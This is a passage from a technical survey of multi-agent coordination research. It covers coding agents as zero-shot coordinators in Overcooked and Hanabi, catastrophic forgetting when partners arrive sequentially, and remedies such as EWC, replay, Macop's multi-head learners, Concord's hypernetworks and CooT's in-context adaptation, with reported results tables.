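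Even in Hanabi, high inter-seed scores did not lead to high scores with more human-like partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested self-play agents with bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. Agents with an ordinary bonus averaged 13.60 points with these bots, and those with a high bonus 11.64. Agents from one version of Off-Belief Learning averaged 19.70, despite a slightly lower inter-seed score.

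### Programs written by coding agents

The same paper, from November 2026, replaces reinforcement learning with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs. Each agent received the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would work with independently written partners. It could test its program only in self-play, and had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the other agents' work. The finished program played without help from the language model.

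The researchers ran each model six times and paired the resulting programs. These are averages over six OvercookedV2 kitchens, in which players lack some of the information they need:

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| MEP | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

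The coding agents also had the best cross-play scores in Yokai. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra reached 7.3, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. With 16 cards, both reached 8.0, while the self-play baseline scored 0. Programs written by different models also worked well together, though this is a harder test than pairing programs from the same model.

An earlier 2026 study by Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by language models coordinated badly even in simple tasks. That study used older models, such as GPT-5.2, which wrote each program in one attempt. Both differences seem to matter, because in the new experiments weaker models still scored lower and agents needed repeated testing and revision to reach high cross-play scores consistently.

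These results show that a learner can cooperate with strangers in these games without a trained partner pool, but they are much weaker evidence that such pools don't work. The Fictitious Co-Play and MEP learners scored badly even with copies of themselves, so most of them had barely learned the task. A pool of competent partners might have done far better. Claude Fable 5.1 also still practised with varied partners, writing alternative ones of its own to check whether its program was robust.

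The coding agents also started with knowledge that the other learners lacked. Separate copies of a model have the same training, which may lead them to choose the same convention. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. In two newly designed kitchens, its programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play agents.

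Hanabi was harder for Claude Fable 5.1's programs, which averaged 19.50 points in inter-seed cross-play, well below the 24.43 of self-play agents with a high entropy bonus. The programs scored 19.34 with the bots trained on human games. With another bot, which follows conventions from a guide for human players, they scored 14.87, or 20.25 if the model had read the guide first, compared with 4.41 for the self-play agents.

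The researchers then combined the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play with a high entropy bonus and an added reward for choosing the same actions as a coding agent's program. When trained with GPT-6 Astra's program, the network scored 24.14 in inter-seed cross-play, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games and 21.97 with the bot that follows the guide. That last score is higher than the 21.05 the bot gets when it plays with itself.

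## What fails when partners arrive one at a time

In the setups described so far, every training partner stays available until the learner finishes training. When partners arrive one at a time, the learner has only what its network retains from earlier partners, plus any recorded games.

### What can no longer be computed

The loss that Lupu and colleagues use for Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) contains three kinds of return and a diversity term. The table shows what happens to each once partner i has left:

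| Term | What it takes to compute | After partner i has left |
|---|---|---|
| J(πᵢ, πᵢ), partner i's self-play score | Games between copies of partner i | Unavailable, but also constant, because partner i has stopped learning |
| J(BR, πᵢ), the learner's score with partner i | New games between the two | Unavailable, and it changes whenever the learner changes |
| J(BR, BR), the learner's self-play score | The learner alone | Still available |
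| JSDᵧ, the diversity term | Games played by every partner, and every partner's action probabilities in all of them | Unavailable |

Losing the second term causes forgetting, because the remaining loss no longer depends on the learner's score with partner i. The learner's self-play score can't replace that term, because a learner that switches from "always left" to "always right" in the lever game still plays perfectly with itself.

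In the earlier example, partner 1 goes left with probability 0.9 and partner 2 with probability 0.1, for a divergence of 0.37. Without partner 1, the average policy in the formula is just partner 2's policy. Dividing partner 2's action probabilities by this average always gives 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the diversity term gives partner 2 no credit for being different and no penalty for learning exactly what partner 1 did. Recordings of partner 1 don't fully solve this, because the formula also requires the probability that partner 1 would have made partner 2's moves.

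If the partners are already trained, only the best-response step remains, and its average over the pool shrinks to the return with the current partner. Recordings can in principle supply the missing returns. Suppose the learner followed policy π_old in the recorded games and now follows π. The contributions of the old partner and the rules of the game cancel, as the transition probabilities did in TrajeDi, so each recorded return only needs the weight

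w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

Reweighting recorded games doesn't require a copy of the partner, but the weights become unreliable as the learner changes. If the learner is now 5% more likely to take each action in a recorded game of 400 steps, that game gets a weight of 1.05⁴⁰⁰, or about 300 million, and far outweighs the others.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, shows why a change of partner resembles a change of task. While a partner's policy μ stays fixed, the learner can treat the partner as part of the environment, with transition probabilities

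P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · μ(b | s),

where a is the learner's action and b is the partner's. Malenfant proves that any policy for the learner earns the same expected return in this single-agent problem as in the original game, provided the partner chooses its actions from the current state. A new partner changes P_μ even though the rules stay the same. Researchers can therefore borrow methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on a sequence of tasks.

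A partner that keeps learning causes a more gradual change. Malenfant gives a bound on how quickly patterns common to successful games can disappear while the learner's policy stays fixed. Suppose half of all games succeed, a pattern appears in 95% of the successful ones, and the partner's updates change the probability of any set of games by at most 0.1. The pattern still appears in at least 0.95 − 0.1/0.5 = 75% of successful games. Replacing the partner can change these probabilities by almost 1, which is too large a change for the bound to guarantee that any pattern survives.

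### Ten rounds with two partners

A small game shows that sequential training can do more than erase old skills. In each of ten rounds, the learner chooses left or right and then sees its reward. With partner A, left earns 1 and right earns 0. With partner B, the rewards are reversed. The learner remembers earlier rounds but is not told which partner it has.

| Learner's rule | Total with A | Total with B | Average |
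|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Start with right, then repeat a move that paid and switch after one that didn't | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

If both partners appear equally often in training, the third rule is best. The learner tests once, and its payoffs with A are a 0 followed by nine 1s.

Now suppose the learner trains with A first. "Always left" scores 10 and the third rule, which tries right first, scores 9, so the learner settles on left. When B replaces A, left stops scoring and the learner switches to right. "Always right" and the third rule both score 10 with B, because they differ only after right scores nothing, which never happens with B. Training with B therefore gives the learner no reason to choose left after right fails. A network that has learned to choose right everywhere else will probably choose it there too, and so score 0 if A returns.

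In joint training, identifying the partner adds 4.5 points per game over the best fixed choice, which averages 5. It adds nothing in either stage of sequential training.

Experiments in Overcooked also suggest that agents learn to identify their partners when this improves their performance. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained learners that could not see their partner. With new partners of varying competence, learners with memory averaged 9.43 soups per game if they had trained with many partners and 5.8 if they had trained with one. Learners without memory averaged 1.08. The learners trained with one partner had also seen fewer situations, so identification may explain only part of the gap between them and those trained with many.

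A second experiment gives more direct evidence. The partners worked at different speeds on two jobs, and the learner could assign them to either. A simple classifier could recover the partners' speeds from the learner's memory, most accurately when the learner had trained with many partners. When the learner could not assign jobs, the classifier's accuracy fell below that for a learner trained with a single partner. The learner therefore needed a use for the information as well as experience with many partners.

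### Measuring what is lost

*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) presents Lifelong Hanabi, a benchmark that measures these effects for a sequence of T partners. Let a(i, j) be the learner's score, from 0 to 1, with partner j just after it has trained with partner i.

- **Average score:** (1/T) Σⱼ a(T, j), the mean over all partners at the end of training.
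- **Forgetting:** the mean over partners j < T of [ max over i < T of a(i, j) ] − a(T, j), which is how far the score with each earlier partner has fallen from its best.
- **Forward transfer at stage t:** the mean of a(t, j) over the partners j > t that the learner has yet to train with.

Dividing the scores in the ten-round game by 10 gives an average score of 0.5 after sequential training. Forgetting is 1, the maximum, and forward transfer after the first stage is 0. Forgetting has to be read with the average score, because a learner that never learned to play with A would show no forgetting.

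*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for continual learning in teams, uses the same names for slightly different measures. Its forgetting score is the proportion of performance lost since the end of training on a task, with early losses counting more. Its forward transfer score compares how quickly the learner improves on a new task with how quickly a fresh learner does. Figures from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

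### Protecting weights and replaying games

One family of remedies, weight regularisation, makes it costly to change the network weights that mattered for earlier partners. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), the best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on one task, the program saves the weights θ* and estimates the importance Fᵢ of each. It then trains on the next task with the loss

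L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the more important weights. The method estimates a weight's importance, Fᵢ, with the Fisher information, which reflects how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's output probabilities. With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 if its importance is 10 and only 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on sequences of ten Atari games. Ordinary agents never learned to play more than one game at a time, while agents with EWC learned several.

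Standard EWC adds a new set of springs for every task. Online EWC keeps a single running total of importance,

F_total(k) = γ · F_total(k − 1) + F(k),

where γ sets how quickly old tasks lose influence. In MEAL, γ is 0.9, so the first of eight partners still has 0.9⁷, or 48%, of its original influence at the end. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) uses the same kind of penalty but measures importance by how much each weight affects the size of the policy's output. None of these methods needs the old partner, but the program must know when one partner leaves and another arrives.

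Replay instead mixes stored experience into the new training. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) presented a version called CLEAR, which trains on half new data and half stored data. It caps weights like those in the formula for recorded returns, so that a few games don't dominate. It also penalises the network for moving away from the action probabilities it had when the data was recorded.

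Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three simulated 3D tasks in rotation. On one task, the average score over training was 29.2 with a separate network for that task, 18.0 with ordinary sequential training and 31.4 with CLEAR. Cutting CLEAR's memory from 50 million steps to 5 million made almost no difference. A single network also did well when trained on all three tasks together, so the loss came from training on them one at a time. They distinguish this loss from interference, where the tasks conflict, as when someone learns to drive on both the left and the right side of the road.

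In the ten-round game, weight regularisation could help preserve "always left", but the first round would still look the same with both partners, and the network would have to choose one move for both. Regularisation cannot protect the rule for switching, because neither stage taught it. Replay could teach that rule only if the memory included suitable mistakes. If the learner copied only successful games, it would see left succeed with A and right succeed with B, but never what to do after a wrong first guess. Recordings from early in training, when the learner was still trying both moves, would be more useful.

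### Five Hanabi partners in sequence

Nekoei and colleagues built a pool of more than 100 Hanabi agents using several self-play methods. They took one agent as the learner and trained it with five others in turn, chosen because they scored poorly with one another and with the learner. Only the learner changed during training. The table shows the results with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. In the last column, the learner had 50 practice updates with each partner before the test.

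| Training | Average score | Forgetting | Average score after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no protection | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sequential, replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Sequential, EWC | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sequential, online EWC | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| All five partners together | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 |

On Hanabi's 25-point scale, plain sequential training averaged about 10 points and joint training averaged 17.5. Online EWC recovered roughly half of the difference. A little practice also raised the plain sequential learner's score, so some of what it had lost was quick to relearn.

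Replay worked much less well in Hanabi than in Rolnick and colleagues' 3D tasks. One likely reason is that an agent can usually recognise a 3D task from what it sees, while a Hanabi game looks the same at the start with every partner. The 3D tasks also repeated, whereas each Hanabi partner appeared only once.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as the optimiser, forgetting fell to 0.15 or less for every method, and to 0.05 with replay. But average scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, and even joint training reached only 0.50. The low forgetting therefore probably reflects slower learning at least as much as better retention.

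Nekoei and colleagues also tested the learners with 20 unseen agents from ten self-play methods:

| Learner and training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play agent, sequential training with replay | 8.23 | 16.32 |
| Ordinary self-play agent, joint training | 8.23 | 17.88 |
| Self-play agent first trained to predict its own cards, sequential training with replay | 17.84 | 19.17 |

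Sequential training gave the ordinary agent more than four fifths of the improvement that joint training did. The agent in the last row also beat the best of the self-play agents, at 18.51, but it had scored 17.84 before it trained with any of the five partners, so most of its success came from the earlier card-prediction task. The learners became more flexible but scored lower in self-play, with the ordinary agent's score falling from 23.89 to 20.91 after sequential training.

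These results suggest that a learner can forget particular partners and still get better with unseen ones, presumably because some of what it learns is useful with many partners. Too much training with one partner may undo this benefit. After each change of partner, the learner's scores with partners it had not yet trained with soon rose, then fell as training continued.

### Eight Overcooked partners in sequence

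The June 2026 version of MEAL includes a similar experiment in four standard Overcooked kitchens. One learner trained with eight frozen partners for 100 million steps each, in this order:

1. three partners trained with BRDiv to be incompatible with one another
2. a planning program that imitates a human cook
3. a partner that handles only onions
4. a partner that handles only plates
5. a partner that acts at random
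6. a partner that never moves

Tomilin and colleagues compared ordinary sequential training, online EWC and online MAS, testing each with one output head shared by all partners and with a separate head for each partner.

With ordinary training, the learner's scores with each partner collapsed soon after that partner left, and in the Coordination Ring kitchen the final learner delivered almost no soup. Learners trained with online EWC or online MAS forgot much less and scored higher. In that kitchen, all three methods had reached similar peak scores with each partner, so the difference was in how well the learners retained what they had learned.

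Separate heads helped online EWC and online MAS, especially in the harder kitchens, but didn't help ordinary training. Their penalties protect the shared layers while each head specialises in one partner. Without that protection, training with a new partner changes the shared layers, so an old head no longer receives the signals it learned to use. In MEAL's experiments with changing kitchens, by contrast, separate heads mattered more than any other design choice the researchers tested.

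The learner is given its partner's identity in both training and testing, so this experiment doesn't test whether it can identify a partner itself. With a stranger, somebody would still have to choose which head to use. The learner also never played with partners from outside the sequence, and the comparison doesn't include a jointly trained learner, so it doesn't show how much performance was still missing.

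The scores are also an uncertain sign of cooperation. MEAL defines a score of 1 as the number of soups the best cook could deliver alone. In Coordination Ring, the protected learners kept scores near or above 1 with their earliest partners. But a learner could score close to 1 by doing all the work itself, a habit that the last two partners encourage. Soup counts therefore can't show whether the learners remembered how to cooperate or worked alone.

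### Can the partners simply be stored?

If the partners are computer programs, the simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep them. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022) points out that without limits on resources, a learner could store all its data and retrain whenever necessary. Rolnick and colleagues note that researchers using simulations usually avoid forgetting by training on everything at once. The partners in *Lifelong Hanabi* and MEAL could also have stayed available, but the researchers removed them to study forgetting.

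Storage is rarely the main expense. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of storing ImageNet, a large image collection, at 66 cents a month and the cost of training a model on it once at $500. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) puts the cost of storing a year of data for its own image-recognition system at about $20. A developer who owns both the simulator and the partners can keep access to earlier partners by storing them.

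Computation can still be a problem. At 100 million steps per partner, training with eight partners takes 800 million steps in a single pass, but 3.6 billion if the learner is retrained from scratch with all partners so far each time a new one arrives. With 100 partners, retraining takes about 50 times as many steps as a single pass. Continuing to train the existing learner would take less computation, as would retraining only after several partners had arrived.

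Human partners cannot be stored for later training, and recordings of them are a limited substitute because people react to the agent they are working with. In *Out of sync* (2026), 17 student teams each worked with an AI teammate for five weekly sessions. Some teammates challenged quick agreement, while others drew in quieter members. From the first session, students adapted their language to the AI's persona. The study looked at conversation rather than gameplay, but recorded games have the same weakness, since they show how someone responded to an earlier version of the learner and may not show how that person would respond to the current one.

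Agents owned by other companies raise a similar difficulty. A company may offer its agent only as an online service, and can change or withdraw it without supplying a copy. A developer could train an imitator on recorded games, but the recordings would provide little evidence of how the agent would act in situations it never met.

Small devices can also run short of storage. Verwimp and colleagues give the example of household robots, which have to adapt to a particular home using little memory or computing power. Sending the data elsewhere may also be unacceptable. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images from inside homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for use in training.

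A trained network can retain information about its data, so deleting the recordings does not remove the privacy problem. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that privacy may require the network to forget, which continual learning tries to prevent. If a former user wants their data erased, a learner that has stored none of their games may still not comply if its protected weights preserve that user's habits.

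## Adding new partners without forgetting earlier ones

Weight regularisation can protect what a network has learned about earlier partners, but it doesn't identify the current partner. A single output layer may also be unable to represent conflicting responses. One remedy is to give the network several output heads and choose among them.

Macop, the 2023 method from *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, combines this remedy with a search for new training partners. It generates them in small batches, so nobody has to decide in advance how many the learner needs. While training with one partner, the learner cannot play with earlier ones. In games with more than two players, a "partner" may be a group of teammates.

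### Searching for partners the learner can't handle

CoMeDi keeps its partners different by pairing each new one with all the earlier ones. Macop instead pairs each new partner with the learner, which it uses as a substitute for the earlier partners. If the learner still plays well with all the earlier partners, a competent new partner that scores badly with the learner must differ from each of them.

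A theorem supports this reasoning. It calls two partners μ and μ′ ε-similar if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of any complete game by more than a proportion ε. For any learner π, the expected returns then satisfy

(1 − ε) · J(π, μ) ≤ J(π, μ′) ≤ (1 + ε) · J(π, μ).

For example, if ε is 0.1 and the learner averages 100 with μ, it must average between 90 and 110 with μ′. If it averages only 60, the two partners cannot be that similar.

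Partners easily count as different under this definition. If one partner is 1% more likely than another to choose each of the 100 actions in a game, it is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely to produce that game. The theorem therefore rules out near-copies of earlier partners, but the drop in the learner's score is better evidence that a new partner needs a different response.

The n partners in a batch train to maximise

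(1/n) Σᵢ J(BR(μᵢ), μᵢ) + α_div · JSD(μ₁, …, μₙ) − α_inc · (1/n) Σᵢ J(π, μᵢ).

The first term rewards partners for playing well with their own best responses, which train alongside them. The second rewards different action choices in the same state, and the third penalises partners for playing well with the current learner, which stays fixed during this stage. The weights α_div and α_inc were both 0.1 in the experiments.

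Such a small penalty favours new conventions that score as well as the old ones. Suppose the learner can already follow partners to three corners of the corner game, and the remaining corner is worth 0.75. Without the diversity term, a partner heading for a familiar corner worth 1 contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and one heading for the remaining corner contributes 0.75. A search for high regret would choose the remaining corner, but Macop chooses it only if the diversity term makes up the difference.

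Most of the experiments used batches of four partners. To produce a new batch, the program trains modified copies of the four current partners, which gives eight candidates. It removes the two that score lowest with their own best responses, then the two with which the learner scores highest. This procedure does not exclude saboteurs that cooperate only after a secret handshake.

### Adding a head and protecting the shared layers

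The learner's network has shared layers, including a recurrent memory, and one or more output heads. The idea of separate heads comes from MACPro, a method for sequences of tasks. For each partner in the batch, Macop follows these steps:

1. It adds a new output head.
2. It trains the new head and the shared layers with the partner, while the old heads stay frozen.
3. It tests the new head and all the old ones with the partner.
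4. It keeps the new head only if that head does well enough compared with the best old one.

In step 2, the learner maximises

J(π, μ) − α_reg · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖φ − φᵢ‖,

where φ stands for the current weights of the shared layers, φᵢ is the copy saved when head i finished training, and m is the number of heads already in place. Unlike elastic weight consolidation (EWC), this penalty holds back all the shared weights equally. In tests on two scenarios, removing it lowered scores more than removing the diversity term, the incompatibility term or both.

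In step 4, if R_new is the new head's average return and R_old is the best average among the old heads, the program keeps the new head when

(R_new − R_old) / R_old ≥ λ.

For example, a return of 0.9 is a 12.5% improvement over 0.8. The experiments set λ to 0, so a new head only had to match the best old one. Extra heads take little storage because each has two layers of at most 64 units, or about 4,500 weights in a game with six actions.

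After training with the whole batch, the program generates another. It stops when

minᵢ J(π, μᵢ) / [ (1/n) Σᵢ J(BR(μᵢ), μᵢ) ] ≥ 0.5,

where the μᵢ are the new partners, with which the learner hasn't yet trained. In other words, it stops when the learner's lowest score with any of them is at least half of what they average with their own best responses. The paper interprets this as a sign that the learner has covered the space of possible partners. The threshold is lenient, however, and the search may simply have failed to find an incompatible partner that exists.

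### Twenty-eight partners and ten heads

In Predator-Prey, one of the test games, two predators chase three prey that move at random. The predators earn 1 point when they catch the same prey at the same time, so the learner, which controls one predator, must work out which prey its partner is chasing.

In the first batch, three partners went after the first prey and one went after the second. The learner kept a head for each preference. The second batch included a partner that had learned to catch the third prey, and the learner added another head. By the end of training, the learner had trained with 28 partners over seven batches and had 10 heads.

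With λ at 0, the program discarded a new head only if an old one did better. This happened with 18 of the 28 partners, so the learner could often reuse what it had already learned. The remaining ten heads still seem like more than three preferences require. Some may respond to finer differences in how partners chase their prey, but a low λ also leads to redundant heads, according to the paper.

The run met the stopping condition at the second batch but continued because the program requires at least four, so meeting the condition once is weak evidence that no incompatible partners remain.

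### Results in eight scenarios

The researchers tested Macop in two versions of each of four games: Level-Based Foraging, Predator-Prey, StarCraft battles, and a game in which agents must spread out over landmarks. The table shows average returns relative to plain fine-tuning, which trains a single network with Macop's partners one after another, without any protection against forgetting.

| Scenario | Macop | "TrajeDi" | LIPO | Fictitious Co-Play |
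|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, one item | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Foraging, four items | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Three prey moving at random | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.17 |
| Five prey that flee | 2.14 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 1.34 |
| Two landmarks | 1.66 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Three landmarks | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| StarCraft, two enemy groups | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, six separate enemies | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
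| Average gain over fine-tuning | 60% | 42% | 36% | 26% |

No method did significantly better than Macop in any scenario, and Macop significantly outperformed all seven alternatives in both landmark games. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline, though. Macop's average score was about 13% higher than TrajeDi's.

In another experiment to measure forgetting, the researchers trained learners with partners collected from all the methods, one at a time in a fixed order. This is closer to partners arriving from outside than Macop's usual training, in which the program chooses each partner to suit the current learner.

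If a(k, j) is the average return with partner j after training with partner k, backward transfer is the average of a(k, j) − a(j, j) over all pairs in which partner j came before partner k. A negative value means that the learner has forgotten.

| Scenario | Macop | Replay (CLEAR) | EWC | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, four items | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| Three prey moving at random | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
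| Three landmarks | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| StarCraft, two enemy groups | −0.02 | −0.50 | −1.02 | −1.24 |

Macop forgot almost nothing in any of the four scenarios. Replay forgot nearly as little in two of them, but it needs recordings of games with earlier partners, while Macop needs only saved weights. In the three-prey scenario, Macop scored 0.16 lower with new partners than a fresh learner trained with each of them, while replay scored 0.05 lower. Protecting old skills may have made new ones harder to learn, although these scores varied widely between runs.

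EWC may have performed poorly partly because it had no separate heads. Tomilin and colleagues found that separate heads helped online EWC in their eight-partner Overcooked experiment, which did not include Macop.

### How fair was the comparison?

The three pool-based baselines in the eight-scenario table are simplified versions of the original methods:

- **"TrajeDi"** compares partners' action choices one state at a time instead of over whole trajectories. It also trains the partners before the learner instead of together with it.
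- **LIPO** lowers the scores of randomly chosen pairs of partners instead of each partner's highest cross-play score.
- **Fictitious Co-Play** uses six fully trained partners instead of 96 and leaves out the less skilled early versions, which had mattered greatly in the original experiments.

The baselines also trained for only about 2 million steps each, half for the partners and half for the learner, while Macop's run with 28 partners used more than 7 million according to the published settings. A larger pool of partners might not have been enough for the baselines to match Macop, because in the two scenarios where the researchers tested larger pools, TrajeDi stopped improving before it reached 15 partners and stayed well below Macop.

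The choice of test partners probably favoured Macop as well. The researchers pooled the partners generated by all the methods, including those each learner had trained with. If the test for three prey included all 28 partners from the run described above and six from each pool-based baseline, Macop would have generated 28 of the 46. The test included neither human partners nor ones written by independent designers.

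### Choosing a head by trial

Macop's other advantage is that it can play trial games with each test partner. It tries every head in a few games, then uses the one with the highest average return. The trial games don't count towards its score. The test is therefore not strictly zero-shot, and the pool-based baselines had no such trial games.

The method depends on using trial games to choose a head. Picking a trained head at random instead eliminated the 60% gain over fine-tuning. A version with one protected head, which needs no trial games, gained only 9%. A fairer comparison would let the other methods use the same number of trial games, for example to choose among several learners.

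Trials also take time and can lead the program to choose the wrong head. Playing three one-minute games with each of ten heads would take a human partner half an hour. If one head succeeds in 80% of games and another in 60%, the program would still choose the worse one about 30% of the time after three games with each, assuming it breaks ties at random. Adding more heads makes it more likely that one suits the new partner, but it also requires more trials.

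TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, and Ni and colleagues' agent avoid such trials by observing what the partner does, but both need the whole pool of partners during training.

### Generating a policy for each recognised partner

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One by One, Continual Coordinating with Humans via Hyper-Teammate Identification*, combine recognition with sequential training, because people tend to arrive one after another. Their method, Concord, has two main parts:

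- A recognition module produces an identity e for the current teammate.
- A hypernetwork, which is a network that generates the weights of another network, turns this identity into a policy.

The policy's weights are θ = h(e; ψ), where ψ denotes the hypernetwork's own weights. Macop assigns a new partner either an existing head or a new, separate one, whereas a hypernetwork can produce a slightly different policy for each identity. For example, if a new cook behaves much like an earlier one but prefers a different pot, a similar identity could produce a slightly adjusted version of the earlier policy. Guan and colleagues designed the method both to prevent forgetting and to reuse useful knowledge in this way.

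Concord was tested in several multi-agent games, with both simulated people and real participants, and reportedly outperformed multiple baselines. The tests with real participants address a weakness in the evidence for Macop, because these partners weren't produced by any of the training methods being compared.

A hypernetwork can itself forget. *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (2019) examined this in image classification, where a hypernetwork generated a classifier for each task in a sequence. Without protection, its accuracy on earlier tasks quickly fell to chance. Continuing to train an ordinary network in the same way did no comparable damage. The remedy is to penalise changes in the weights that the hypernetwork would generate for earlier tasks. With T − 1 earlier tasks, the penalty is

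β · 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ ‖h(eₜ; ψ) − h(eₜ; ψ*)‖²,

where eₜ is the identity of earlier task t, ψ* is a copy of the hypernetwork's weights saved before the new task, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Applied to partners, this would require storing an identity for each of them, but not the partners themselves or recordings of their games.

With partners, the recognition module must also keep identifying earlier ones correctly. If later training changes the identity it assigns to a returning partner, the hypernetwork will generate the wrong policy, even if the hypernetwork's own weights are well protected.

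Another option is to store knowledge about each partner outside the network. For example, a household robot could keep a separate list of each person's capabilities, like those that Tisnikar and colleagues estimate. Learning about one person would then not overwrite what the robot knew about another, though it would still have to recognise each person when they returned.

### Adapting without changing the network

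In-context learning requires no further training. The network's weights stay fixed, and its input includes a record of recent games. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to new partners with a transformer called the Coordination Transformer.

They first create partners with private rewards, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), and train a best response to each. They select 36 varied pairs and record their games. The transformer then learns from examples with three parts:

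- a context C, consisting of recorded games between one partner and its best response
- a separate game state s
- the action â that this best response would choose in state s.

Training minimises −log p(â | s, C). Since s doesn't follow directly from the recorded games, the transformer can't simply continue the sequence and must infer from the context how to respond to this partner.

CooT starts with an empty context for each new partner. It adds a recording of each game after it ends, keeping only the latest five. The researchers ran 50 games in a row with each test partner. Two of the baselines in the table were single learners trained with partner pools, one using HSP and the other Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP). The last column shows a network that imitated the same best responses as CooT but remembered only the current game.

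| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | MEP | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 28.1 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 16.6 | 22.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 1.9 | 15.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 127.4 | 105.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 22.8 | 93.6 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 52.9 |

Not all of CooT's lead comes from adaptation. In Bothway Coordination, it scored almost twice as much as the HSP learner, but a simpler imitator with no memory scored 99.0, so good examples to imitate were evidently enough there. In the kitchen with several recipes, CooT scored more than twice as much as the imitator with memory, so the record of earlier games probably mattered more there.

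CooT improved over roughly the first 15 games with a new partner. Updating the HSP learner's weights during the same games barely changed its average, from 56.2 to 56.3. When the researchers suddenly replaced one partner with another that had different preferences, CooT took one to six games to reach its usual score with the new partner.

Thirty-six people also played eight consecutive rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. Their scores averaged 63.5 with CooT, 53.0 with MEP, 51.0 with an imitator and 40.5 with HSP, although the CooT scores varied most. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP, at 3.1 against 2.9, but it had needed more than eight rounds to reach its best scores with simulated partners.

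CooT's weights no longer change, so it doesn't forget earlier partners through new training. But after five games with a new partner, its context contains no recordings of the previous one, so CooT would have to adapt to that partner again if it returned. Keeping more games isn't a simple solution, because scores fell when the context held more than five.

The transformer also needs data from varied partners before it plays with new ones. Cutting the number of training partners from 36 to 12 lowered CooT's score by 24%. The transformer can learn from recordings, so the original partners don't have to stay available, but someone must first train a best response to each. The test partners came from the same initial pool as the training partners and had the same kinds of private reward, so these results mostly show that CooT can adapt to new partners of familiar types.

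### When new partners are less familiar

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* used a harder test and found almost no adaptation in two general in-context methods. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), on which CooT builds, predicts expert actions. Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a network on records of agents improving from random to expert play, so that it can reproduce this improvement with a new partner.

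The training data came from games with 80 partners, all trained by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules and ranged from cooks that contribute very little to cooks that can finish orders alone. The table gives average returns, including those of an agent that acts at random and of a third method, AMAGO, which uses the same recordings to train a network with memory to maximise reward.

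| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Most of these points came from the partners that could work alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, AD and DPT scored 40 with these partners, and the random agent scored between 35 and 40. With the least capable partners, the trained agents usually scored nothing. In one kitchen, DPT averaged −23.4 with them, while the random agent scored 0.

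Scores stayed almost flat over 100 games with the same partner. Increasing the context from 250 to 2,000 steps brought no consistent improvement, and neither did including the partner's actions. Larger networks helped only modestly.

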